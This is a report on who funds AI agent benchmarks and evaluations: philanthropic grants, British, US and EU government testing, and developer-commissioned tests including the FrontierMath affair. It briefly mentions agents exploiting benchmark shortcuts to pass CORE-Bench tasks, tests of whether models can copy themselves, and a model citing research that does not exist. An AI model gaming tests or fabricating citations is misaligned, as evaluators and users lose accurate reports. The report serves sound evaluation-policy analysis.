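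According to the call's page, which Coefficient Giving still hosts, anyone could apply, including academics, nonprofits and individuals, and companies could receive money restricted to one project. The foundation expected to give each project $300,000 to $3 million over six months to two years, including the cost of model use and computing. Each project had to create a set of tasks in which an agent acts on an outside environment, such as a computer or the internet, and produce results for at least one agent.

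The foundation judged proposals mainly on three properties:

- **Construct validity**, meaning that the test measures what its makers say it measures. The foundation preferred tasks from real jobs to games, because nobody knows what a high score in a game implies for the economy.
- **Consequential tasks.** The hardest ones should take an expert in a common, well-paid occupation at least a few hours.
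- **A continuous scale**, so that scores rise gradually as agents improve. Partial credit for unfinished tasks is one way to get this.

In return, the foundation would accept benchmarks that had only ten or twenty tasks, relied on human graders, or cost hundreds or thousands of dollars per task to run. This passes some of the cost on to whoever uses the benchmark later. Running twenty $1,000 tasks once each would cost $20,000.

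The call excluded tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, tests of their values or fairness, and projects mainly meant to build better agents. It closed in July 2024. A companion call for surveys, experiments and forecasts about AI's effects had already closed after awarding $2 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*.

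### What did the grants produce?

The 15 grants in the table total $17.9 million, roughly 70% of the $25 million. They range from $397,350 to the $2,946,250 recorded in Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development*. The amounts come from grant pages of Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures, except the one for Stanford's project on research ideas, which comes from a copy of the foundation's record, Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark*. A dash marks a grant with no clearly linked benchmark, though the project may have published one.

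| Recipient | Subject of the benchmark | Amount | Linked result | Grant record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Biology research | $2,946,250 | LAB-Bench (2024) | Good Ventures |
| Stanford University | Cybersecurity | $2,937,000 | Cybench (2024) | Good Ventures |
| New York University | Cyber operations | $2,077,350 | – | Good Ventures |
| Center for Open Science | Evaluating, replicating and conducting research | $1,700,000 | ReplicatorBench (February 2026) | Good Ventures |
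| Algorithmic Research Group | Speeding up AI research | $1,052,500 | – | Good Ventures |
| Princeton University | Software engineering | $1,045,620 | – | Good Ventures |
| Stanford University | Ideas for AI research | $880,000 | – | Longterm Wiki |
| Princeton University | AI research and development | $863,143 | Probably part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, HAL (October 2025) | Open Philanthropy |
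| University of Illinois | Hacking | $800,000 | – | Good Ventures |
| Boston University | Academic machine-learning research | $756,396 | – | Good Ventures |
| University of California, Berkeley | Software engineering | $739,866 | – | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Oxford | Replicating computational science papers | $622,167 | – | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Web-based office work | $547,452 | TheAgentCompany (December 2024) | Good Ventures |
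| Cambridge in America | Data science | $517,693 | – | Good Ventures |
| Matthew Kenney | Speeding up AI research | $397,350 | Probably ML Research Benchmark (October 2024) | Open Philanthropy |

Kenney's *ML Research Benchmark* (2024) acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy but doesn't name a grant. The smaller grant probably paid for it, because the paper came out only two months after the award to Algorithmic Research Group, Kenney's organisation.

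LAB-Bench and Cybench have the clearest record of use. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* reports that government institutes in the UK and the US used both benchmarks to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. But LAB-Bench soon started to saturate. By early 2025, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten people in two of five categories.

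FutureHouse, a nonprofit, planned for LAB-Bench to stay in use for longer. It published 80% of the questions and kept 20% private to check for contamination. The UK institute's open library of tests includes the benchmark, and Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench* page explains how to run it. LABBench2, a successor with more realistic questions, followed in 2026.

### Two projects in detail

The Carnegie Mellon project simulated a software company. Agents have to use its chat system, code repository, shared files and project planner, and ask for help from colleagues played by an AI model. According to *TheAgentCompany* (2024), 20 students, engineers and project managers spent about 3,000 hours over two months making the 175 tasks, or about 17 hours per task. The grant comes to about $3,100 per task, not far above the $2,520 per question in the earlier illustrative case.

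The best agent in the paper, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30% of the tasks and scored 39% with partial credit. It cost about $4 per task, or about $740 for a full run, which is a reasonable price for a university group. But the researchers say they lacked the resources to measure how well human professionals do. If three people had each spent two hours on every task at $100 an hour, this human baseline would have cost $105,000, or about a fifth of the grant. Without it, the 30% completion rate is hard to use as evidence for claims about jobs, which the foundation wanted the benchmark to inform.

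In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), other researchers reused the benchmark's simulated company to test agents that have a very large set of tools. They chose this benchmark because it was closer to real applications than others and gave agents far more possible actions.

The Center for Open Science shared its grant with Old Dominion University, Pennsylvania State University and the University of Notre Dame (Wu, 2024, *Whether LLM agents can evaluate, replicate, and independently conduct the research process*). Their benchmark, *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026), appeared 19 months after the award. It tests whether agents can repeat a published social-science study on new data. An agent extracts the claim and method from the paper, looks for suitable data, plans and runs the analysis, and then decides whether the claim held up.

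The benchmark has only 39 studies, but it divides them into 3,128 gradable checkpoints, which provide the gradual scale requested in the call. In 19 of the 39 studies, human researchers had found that the new data did not support the claim, so an agent that declared every study sound would get about half the final verdicts wrong.

ReplicatorBench cost more than its grant suggests because its correct answers come from replications that human teams had already carried out for SCORE, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. Without them, the Center for Open Science would have had to commission 39 replications of its own. But the $1.7 million grant also covered other research abilities, so dividing it by 39 would overstate what the foundation paid for each study.

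ReplicatorBench found that AI agents could design and run analyses well but struggled to find new data. The newest model it tested, GPT-5, was already six months old when the paper came out, so a funder who wanted to know whether this was still true of the latest models would have had to pay for more testing.

### When the grant ends before the faults appear

A grant of up to two years may end before a benchmark's flaws become apparent. CORE-Bench, first published in 2024, tests whether AI agents can rerun the code behind scientific papers and report the results. It comes from the group of Arvind Narayanan, who led the Princeton project on AI research and development, but it is unclear whether that project's grant paid for it.

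*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined the hardest version of CORE-Bench after agents had nearly solved it. The paper reports errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and shortcuts that agents could use to pass 20. Earlier agents had rarely got far enough into a task to encounter either, so even a careful review at launch could have missed many of these faults.

The researchers corrected the benchmark and added new tasks, for a total of 39. One agent then passed all of them, and the next four scored 97.4%. Nadgir and colleagues still learned something from the benchmark, though most funders would probably see little reason to pay for a test with scores that high. They ran five agents five more times and prompted each one to rate its confidence in its answer. The agents passed 93% of the attempts, but their average stated confidence was 32%, and no agent's confidence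 distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

They also ran a small randomised experiment in which people reproduced the results of 20 papers with or without an agent's help. The agent cut the time by more than half. The true saving was probably larger, because a fifth of the people working alone hit the three-hour limit before finishing. An experiment like this comes close to answering the 2023 call's questions about agents' effects on real work. A grant for upkeep and further study could pay for such an experiment, which needs no new benchmark.

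### What came after the first call?

The foundation opened a second call in February 2025, this time with up to $5 million per project. Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* gives a minimum of $200,000 and a deadline of 1 April 2025, and describes three aims:

- harder benchmarks for abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe, such as cyberattacks or automated AI research
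- better methods, including ways to predict what future models will be able to do
- better access to models and better software for outside evaluators.

The standards had risen since 2023. The hardest tasks in the first call had to take an expert a few hours, while tasks in the second would ideally take world-class experts several days. Benchmark makers also had to keep a representative set of items private and compare scores on the private and public items to check whether contamination had inflated the results.

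Applying was meant to be quick. The first form took up to an hour, and applicants who passed that stage spent another two to six hours on a full proposal. A staff member then investigated the project and settled the budget with the applicant. Most applicants rejected at the first stage got no feedback. The foundation's page for this second call gives neither a total nor a list of awards, so it is hard to tell what it funded or how many good proposals it turned down.

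One critic, replying to the announcement, called AI companies' safety frameworks a form of "safety-washing" and doubted that tests such as Cybench help anyone decide what to do. Open Philanthropy answered that AI companies weren't the main audience, and that voluntary frameworks shouldn't determine in the long run which models get released. It called Cybench useful but imperfect evidence of what models can do in cyberattacks, and agreed that tests must become harder and more robust before people can rely on them.

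The government testing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 partly supports the foundation's answer, because it shows that officials wanted the results. But it doesn't show that any result changed a decision, which is what would justify the cost.

### Project grants and general support

A project grant pays for a particular benchmark, while general support lets an organisation decide how to spend the money across its work. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Only $70,000 of the total, or 0.15%, is labelled for a benchmark, to improve FrontierMath. Another $2.74 million was for tracking data centres and $600,000 for computing.

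The label understates what Coefficient Giving has contributed to Epoch's benchmarks, since general support can also pay for the staff who build them and the computing to run them. How much of that support went to benchmarks is unknown, because Epoch doesn't break it down by project.

General support is also better than small project grants for maintaining benchmarks. At $100 an hour, a $70,000 grant would pay for 700 hours of expert time. That is a little over two hours for each of the first 300 FrontierMath problems, too little to fully check problems this hard. An organisation with general support can start a full check when it finds a fault, without first writing a proposal and waiting for an answer.

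But a funder can more easily see what a project grant paid for. Carnegie Mellon received $547,452 and published 175 tasks that anyone can inspect. Nobody outside Epoch can say how many benchmark questions the $22.7 million will produce, and Epoch may decide that other research is more important. A funder could combine the advantages of both kinds of grant by giving general support and asking for a short yearly account of spending on building, running and repairing benchmarks.

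### Who else gives money?

METR depends on a wider group of donors. It describes a gift through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED, as its first "institutional-scale" funding, but doesn't give the amount on its funding page. Its other donors include people from the trading firm Jane Street, the Sijbrandij Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and several funds that pool many people's donations. The UK's AI Security Institute has also contributed. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free tokens from them.

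Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, has helped fund several of these projects. Kapoor and colleagues thank it, Open Philanthropy and two Princeton programmes for funding HAL. Schmidt Sciences also supported a pilot of Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems in December 2025, but Epoch doesn't state the amount.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It gave Epoch $646,000 in 2026 and has recommended grants to METR. It also funds smaller projects. The University of Rhode Island reports that the fund awarded $163,000 to Sarah Brown's laboratory for a benchmark of how well agents do *fair* data science. This project might not have qualified for Open Philanthropy's 2023 call, which excluded tests of fairness.

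Individual donors can also fund early work that might be too uncertain for a large grant. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave Epoch $200,000 in January 2025 to try out a new benchmark. That is almost three times what Coefficient Giving has given Epoch in grants labeled as benchmark funding.

### Did the grants help people build better agents?

A benchmark shows developers where their agents fail, so it can speed up the progress that worries the funder. Critics raised this objection to two of the grants. Karthik Narasimhan, who led Princeton's software engineering project, says his goal is to build intelligent agents. Graham Neubig, who led the Carnegie Mellon project, co-founded All Hands AI, which develops the software-development agent OpenHands.

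The objection applies to more than these two. FutureHouse, which received the largest grant in the table, exists to build AI systems that can do scientific research. The ReplicatorBench team also built its own agent to test on the benchmark.

Before Open Philanthropy launched the call, Ajeya Cotra, who led the work, asked 47 senior people working full-time on reducing catastrophic risks from AI whether it would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, 4 had no idea and 1 leaned negative. About 37% felt torn or found the question complicated. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no overall view. He feared that such tests might give a false sense of security, and that nobody had a workable plan if they revealed dangerous abilities.

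The survey was a sensible check, but Cotra chose the respondents herself. They all worked in one field, where many people already believed that measuring AI's abilities was important.

In its call for proposals, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI but concluded that the benefits outweighed this risk. It refused proposals mainly about improving agents, but accepted that some projects would improve agents along the way, because a benchmark is hard to interpret if its makers have tried only a weak agent. Staff also suggested leaving some benchmarks unpublished to reduce the risk.

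Both sides can cite the results. *TheAgentCompany* used OpenHands for nearly all its tests and reported specific weaknesses. On many tasks, for example, the agent got stuck because it could not close a welcome message. OpenHands' developers could use such findings directly. But the paper tested existing versions of the agent, so the evidence doesn't suggest that the project used its grant mainly to develop OpenHands.

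The effect on other developers could be larger. *TheAgentCompany* suggests that AI models are better at programming than at office administration partly because prominent benchmarks such as SWE-bench have focused developers on code. If so, a new benchmark for administration and finance might lead developers to put more effort into automating those jobs too. Testing the paper's hypothesis would require comparing abilities with and without a prominent benchmark.

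At $25 million, the grants were small, equal to 0.5% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. Developers can also pay for such tests themselves, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. Refusing the grants would therefore probably have slowed AI progress very little and left governments with fewer public tests. The case for refusing is stronger when a benchmark would help developers build a dangerous ability they have not yet worked on. Keeping the benchmark private is also most useful in those cases.

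### Depending on one large donor

Coefficient Giving gave about 96% of the money on Epoch's list of donations, counting only those with stated amounts. The rest comes to $2.2 million since 2023, less than a tenth of the October 2026 grant. More than half of that came from Tallinn or the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so Epoch's smaller donors are not all independent of one another. The list leaves out donations under $70,000 and Epoch's income from contracts, some with AI companies, so Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch's total income is lower than 96%.

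Having a single large donor lets Epoch plan further ahead and spend less time raising money than if it had to find the same $22.7 million in about 45 grants of $500,000. But the donor could change its plans for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work.

Coefficient Giving recently cut back its funding in a neighbouring field. In early February 2026, it closed a call for proposals for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning. Less than three weeks later, it announced in *AI for Forecasting and Sound Reasoning* that it was winding down the fund behind the call. It would still consider the proposals it had received but expected to fund fewer than planned. Epoch would have trouble replacing its main donor after a similar decision, unless the donor gave it a year or two of warning or a final grant to cover the transition.

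METR's longer list of donors should make it less dependent on any one of them, though METR doesn't say how much each gives. If one donor provides most of its income, losing that donor could still force cuts.

People in a field with few funders and few evaluators also tend to know one another or move between the two groups. Cotra led Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, and now works at METR. Her husband, Paul Christiano, founded the research centre where METR began as a team. Open Philanthropy disclosed the relationship in its $25 million call in 2023, and METR's predecessor could not apply. That dealt with the conflict of interest but excluded a leading group of agent evaluators. If the field had had several large funders, the group could have applied to another one for the same kind of work.

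## What do governments pay for?

Britain plans to spend £60 million (about $80 million) a year until 2030 on its AI Security Institute, which tests leading AI models. Each year's spending is more than three times the $25 million total for Open Philanthropy's call for agent benchmarks. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, gives its own testing centre $10 million a year.

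Governments support evaluation by employing their own testers, giving grants to outside researchers, hiring evaluators on contract and providing computing time. Researchers with a grant usually choose their own methods and publish what they find. When a government hires evaluators on contract, it specifies the work and may keep the results private.

| Channel | Example | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| In-house testing | Britain's AI Security Institute | £66 million in 2025–26 |
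| Research grants | The institute's Challenge Fund | £5 million, with up to £200,000 per project |
| Contracts | Risk evaluations for the EU's AI Office | About €9 million in six lots |
| Public computing | Britain's AI Research Resource and supercomputing programme | Over £1.5 billion |

The computing figure is not a testing budget, because evaluators share these machines with many other researchers.

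### What does Britain buy?

The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which allocated it £66 million for 2025–26. DSIT (2025) plans £60 million a year for the following four years, 9% less than in 2025–26. With inflation of 2% a year, the £60 million in 2029–30 would buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026–27. DSIT's total research budget will grow in real terms over the same period.

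DSIT says the money reflects plans to maintain the institute's current operations. That may be difficult if the institute wants to keep testing every leading model, since the best models keep getting more expensive to run, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Still, few evaluators can plan four years ahead. However, DSIT treats its figures as a guide and may move money away from programmes that underspend or perform poorly.

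The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff. They test leading models before and after release, for example to see how much a model can help with cyberattacks or whether it can copy itself. The institute also gives away software, including Inspect, a tool for running evaluations. This can help other funders get more for their money, because it makes benchmarks they paid for, such as LAB-Bench, easier to run.

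The institute is also putting more than £15 million into outside grants for what it describes as solutions to AI risks. Benchmarks are at most a small part of this. The £5 million Challenge Fund covers subjects such as preventing misuse, protecting critical systems from failure and keeping AI under human oversight, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. If the fund spends the full amount, it will support at least 25 projects.

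A benchmark might qualify, but it would have to be small. The maximum grant is £200,000, or about $265,000. At $2,520 per question, as in the earlier illustrative case, that would pay for about 105 questions and leave nothing for running models. By comparison, Open Philanthropy expected to give at least $300,000 to each project in its 2023 call.

### European contracts for private tests

The European Union's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, and it is hiring outside evaluators to help. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the value of the contracts at €9.08 million, divided into six lots. Five lots each deal with one kind of risk:

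- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- "sociotechnical" risks.

The official notice of July 2025 gave a slightly higher estimate, €9.33 million, according to licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). *Your AI safety org could get EU funding* lists the CBRN lot at €1.8 million and the cyberattack lot at €2 million.

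Under the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender, the contractor holds workshops with the AI Office on each risk to work out how the harm could occur, which scenarios to consider and what level of risk should cause concern, and then develops tests. The new tools will be private to the Commission. As with any private holdout, this guards against contamination but stops outsiders from checking the tests.

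A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI won the CBRN lot, as SecureBio (2026) announced in February. SecureBio, which develops tests for biological threats, is one of at least six members. If they shared the money equally, each would get no more than €300,000.

Almost seven months passed between the July notice and SecureBio's announcement. Leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro more than tripled over a slightly longer period. A test may therefore be too easy by the time a contractor finishes it, unless the contract allows changes to the tasks.

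SecureBio had already won a contract from the US testing centre for similar evaluations. If governments keep such tests to themselves, they may each pay for much the same work. The later buyer probably benefits somewhat from what the contractor learned on the earlier contract. But governments would save more by sharing the tests, which they could do without publishing the questions.

The Commission has also awarded €1.5 million for a pilot project to prepare for EU AI testing facilities (European Commission, *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI*).

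### Grants from research agencies

In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) gives research grants, mostly to universities. NSF describes itself as a major federal funder of AI research on its page *Super Intelligence*, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The agency's total contribution to benchmarks is hard to calculate because a grant may support a researcher's work in general, and papers such as Terminal-Bench's acknowledge the agency's support without giving amounts.

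Research agencies can also help pay for a benchmark before anyone plans to build it. DARPA funded replications that later supplied the correct answers for ReplicatorBench. A careful study with a known result can be reused this way even if its funder had no interest in benchmarks.

NIST has run public evaluations for decades. It spent little on TREC, its programme for evaluating search systems, but funded it long enough for researchers to build on one another's results.

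### What can public computing pay for?

Britain's AI Security Institute has priority access to the country's public AI computing. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that began in 2024, gives researchers and students access to computing, data and software. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House of Representatives committee voted 29–0 in June 2026 for a bill to make the programme permanent. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, argued that without it, only large companies might be able to do advanced AI research.

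Free chips help with some evaluations much more than others. Chips account for nearly all the cost of testing a network design on The Well and about half the cost of running MLE-Bench, but only about 4% of the cost of running PaperBench, where most of the money is spent on model use.

Public computing is therefore most useful for training experiments and for testing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Evaluators of the leading closed models must still pay for access or get it free from the developers.

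### The American testing centre in 2026

The US counterpart of the British institute is NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. METR, a nonprofit, spent almost as much in its latest available accounts, and Epoch AI's October grant from Coefficient Giving was more than twice CAISSI's annual budget.

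The $10 million is also a maximum. Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement in fiscal year 2026, of which up to $10 million was for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. If one expert costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing or contractors such as SecureBio.

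The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, the administration hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent director in November.

The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described reports that the administration had ordered the centre to stop publishing assessments of what leading models can do. Members of Congress began asking about the halt in August.

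Two former officials, speaking anonymously, then told the Associated Press that the White House had recently directed the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that political staff could alter or suppress findings to suit the AI industry. The new reporting line doesn't show that anyone has done so, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing now that the centre doesn't publish.

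Other people think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The president's budget request for 2027 offers some support for this view, as it would raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The extra money would pay for work such as testing commercial AI systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats and analysing leading Chinese models. The administration therefore seems willing to pay for testing, even though it has stopped the public from seeing the results.

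### How much will Congress provide?

Congress has to approve the money, and the proposals for fiscal year 2027 differ widely.

| | 2026 | President's request for 2027 | House bill | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10–11 million | $28 million | – | – |
| NIST | $1.18 billion | $854 million | $1.03 billion | $1.1 billion |
| NSF | $8.75 billion | about $4 billion | $7.0 billion | $8.8 billion |

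A dash means the budget summaries give no separate figure. The NIST row leaves out projects that individual members of Congress requested, although the Senate figure may include some. The House and presidential figures for NSF come from COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), and the Senate figures come from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

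The president's request would more than double CAISSI's budget while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes by 14%. The House bill would cut the laboratories by slightly more. The centre could therefore gain staff while other parts of NIST that work on measurement lose them.

NSF would lose more than half its budget under the president's plan, a fifth under the House bill, and almost nothing under the Senate draft. The difference could decide whether a university group that depends on NSF can start a benchmark. The fiscal year began on 1 October, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a draft on 12 November. When a budget is late, Congress usually funds agencies at about the previous year's level, which makes it hard for them to hire people for new work.

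A separate bill would give the centre a permanent basis in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to provide the money through its annual budget bills. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. The bill uses another new name for the centre, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

Obernolte, who also sponsored this bill, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, more than the British budget. He withdrew the proposal, acknowledging that nobody yet knew exactly how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman also supported an increase but left the amount for later.

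According to the House Science Committee, members added two tasks to the centre's work: research on explaining how AI systems work, and tracking AI systems that do AI research on their own. Obernolte withdrew an amendment that would have let the centre hire as many technical experts as it needed. If the centre published a list of planned tests with the staff and computing each one requires, Congress would have a better basis for choosing between $20 million and $100 million.

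### What can a government do that other funders can't?

Governments can test models against secret information. Judging whether an AI system gives useful help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid may require information that would be dangerous to publish. Officials with security clearances can compare the system's answers with classified material and ask intelligence agencies which abilities would help a real attacker. The British institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the country's electronic intelligence agency.

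Governments can also require access to models by law. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them, so a developer cannot refuse just because it expects a bad result. A foundation can pay for the same test but needs the developer's permission to use an unreleased model. The AI Office needs its contractors because legal powers are of little use without people who can run the tests.

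In the United States, testing has relied more on voluntary cooperation. Under President Biden, leading companies agreed to share details of their models with CAISSI. In September 2026, President Trump asked companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, but by November the administration hadn't said how it would monitor them. In any case, CAISSI's $10 million budget was too small for it to follow every leading developer closely.

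Secret results can be useful if they reach someone who can act on them. The British institute says its early access to models helps it support companies' safety decisions, so a developer could fix a fault before the public learns of it. But a hospital choosing an AI system cannot use an unpublished result, nor can a researcher checking whether the government's test was any good. Secrecy also makes the testers' budget harder to defend, because legislators cannot easily see what the money bought.

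Most of this secrecy is avoidable. The Associated Press story contrasts the government's treatment of AI with the work of the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. Some AI tests need more secrecy than a crash test, because a detailed report on a biological weapons test could help an attacker. Even then, a government could usually publish which models it tested, how many attempts it made and how serious it judged the risk to be, while keeping the questions and answers secret.

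## What do AI developers pay for, and can evaluators stay independent?

AI developers have a more direct interest in benchmark scores than foundations or governments do, because a good score can help them sell a model. They support outside evaluation in four main ways.

| Arrangement | Example | What the developer provides | What the developer can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning a benchmark | OpenAI and FrontierMath | A fee | Who sees the items, if it owns them |
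| Paying for a test of a model | Google and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | A fee | Which model the evaluator tests |
| Funding a grant programme | Anthropic's call for wellbeing benchmarks | Money, model use and technical help | The subject and the choice of applicants |
| Giving free model use | Several developers and METR | Tokens, sometimes before release | Whether access continues, and on what terms |

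Any of these could bias an evaluator's findings, but proving bias requires showing that a result would have been different without the developer's support. It is easier to show that an evaluator was under pressure, for example because a company had to approve its report. Support can damage trust even without bias or pressure, because outsiders cannot easily rule them out.

### Contracts for benchmarks and tests

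Epoch AI, which made FrontierMath, publishes a list of its work for other organisations. Four leading developers appear on it:

- **OpenAI:** the original FrontierMath, followed in 2026 by an audit of its data and a verifier for FrontierMath: Open Problems
- **Google DeepMind:** a joint report, model evaluations in 2025, and a 2026 test of its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath
- **xAI:** model evaluations in 2025
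- **Anthropic:** a small pilot for a new benchmark in 2024.

The list gives no amounts and may omit work worth less than $30,000, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of Epoch's income comes from developers. Epoch says most of its funding comes from grants and donations. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors don't subsidise its customers, and spends any profit mainly on its public research. The pricing protects donors' money, but using the profit this way makes part of the public research depend on contracts.

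Epoch also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI companies as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these investments would gain value when its work matters most. The investments also give Epoch a financial interest in the industry's success, regardless of who Epoch's customers are.

Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports on a paid test, and discloses that Google commissioned the work and that Epoch kept editorial control. Deep Think set records on FrontierMath, with 29% on Tiers 1–3 and 10% on the harder Tier 4. But Epoch also published several weaknesses. A mathematician tried the model on eight problems from his own research, and on six of them it cited work that didn't exist or didn't contain the stated result. He found OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro substantially better in this respect. Deep Think also failed all ten attempts at each of two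 older International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

Epoch was evidently willing to criticise a paying customer's model and to praise a competitor's. But a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to order a test. Commissioned reports could therefore make AI models as a whole look better than they are, even if every report is accurate.

### Grants with the developer's criteria

When an AI developer funds a benchmark through a grant, outsiders usually design it. In 2026, Anthropic launched a $5 million programme for evaluations of how AI affects users' wellbeing, for example when someone turns to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. Grantees also receive model access and technical support. They are to work independently and publish their evaluations as open-source projects, so Anthropic gets no exclusive access to the results.

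The company's influence comes earlier, when it chooses the subject, the criteria and the applicants. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks for at least 100 distinct items if each is a long conversation, or 1,000 if each is a single exchange. It also asks applicants to involve clinical experts and compare AI graders with human ones. At $2,520 an item, the cost in the earlier illustrative case, $5 million would pay for about 20 benchmarks of 100 items each, with nothing left to run them.

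Most of this is ordinary good practice. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in one criterion, that a test should penalise a model for refusing reasonable requests as well as for giving harmful answers, because customers dislike needless refusals. A person in distress would also dislike being turned away by a chatbot, so the criterion is reasonable on its merits, and Anthropic's interest in it is not evidence of bias.

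The developer's knowledge of its users can also shape such tests. Vota (2026), in *Apply Now*, points out that low-income and lower-middle-income countries have a median of 1.1 to 2.4 specialised mental health workers per 100,000 people, compared with 67.2 in high-income countries. People without access to a professional may turn to chatbots. Vota criticises an earlier Anthropic study of emotional conversations for giving no breakdown by country or language. Anthropic's guidance asks applicants to consider regional differences in slang and crisis services, but applicants would know better what to test if the company published that breakdown.

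OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) announced a smaller sum, up to $2 million, for projects that could include datasets and evaluations. More than 1,000 applications arrived, and a panel of internal researchers and experts chose among them. If each grant were $100,000, at most 20 applicants could succeed, or less than 2%. With so many applications to choose from, a company can favour projects that fit its own plans without interfering with a grantee's work.

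### What did OpenAI buy with FrontierMath?

Epoch AI approached several potential funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid for a pilot. OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems, which it owns. According to Epoch's clarification, OpenAI was to receive the statements of all the problems and the solutions to all but 50. Epoch could test any developer's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

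Neither the public nor most contributors knew this when Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before the announcement but received permission only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model and said it had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. Other companies' models had mostly scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Epoch updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support, but did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions.

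That came out in January 2025, after a complaint on the online forum LessWrong. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* reports that the mathematicians had to sign non-disclosure agreements and were not allowed to email about the problems or put them into certain online tools. Many people assumed that only Epoch would hold the questions and answers. A news article from November had reported that AI companies could not train on the problems because they were unpublished. Fortune (2025) called the affair a benchmarking scandal that raised questions about OpenAI's performance claims.

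Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied in the same discussion that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing who funded the work or that OpenAI had access to the data. Epoch later clarified that the contract did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Both accounts can be true if the contract kept only OpenAI's name and access secret. Epoch had told some mathematicians, but not others, that it had funding from an AI lab. So contributors did not hear OpenAI's name because of OpenAI's terms, but Epoch was responsible for not telling all of them that the industry was involved.

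Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. One commenter objected only to Epoch's failure to mention OpenAI's funding and access. Others thought some contributors had taken part to help warn the public about powerful AI and would have refused if they had known a developer would get the problems.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Several readers wanted this in writing. One contributing mathematician doubted that a written promise would help much, since outsiders could hardly check whether OpenAI kept it, and developers often don't notice what is in their own training data. Another reader answered that a written promise would at least create a legal risk if a whistleblower revealed a breach.

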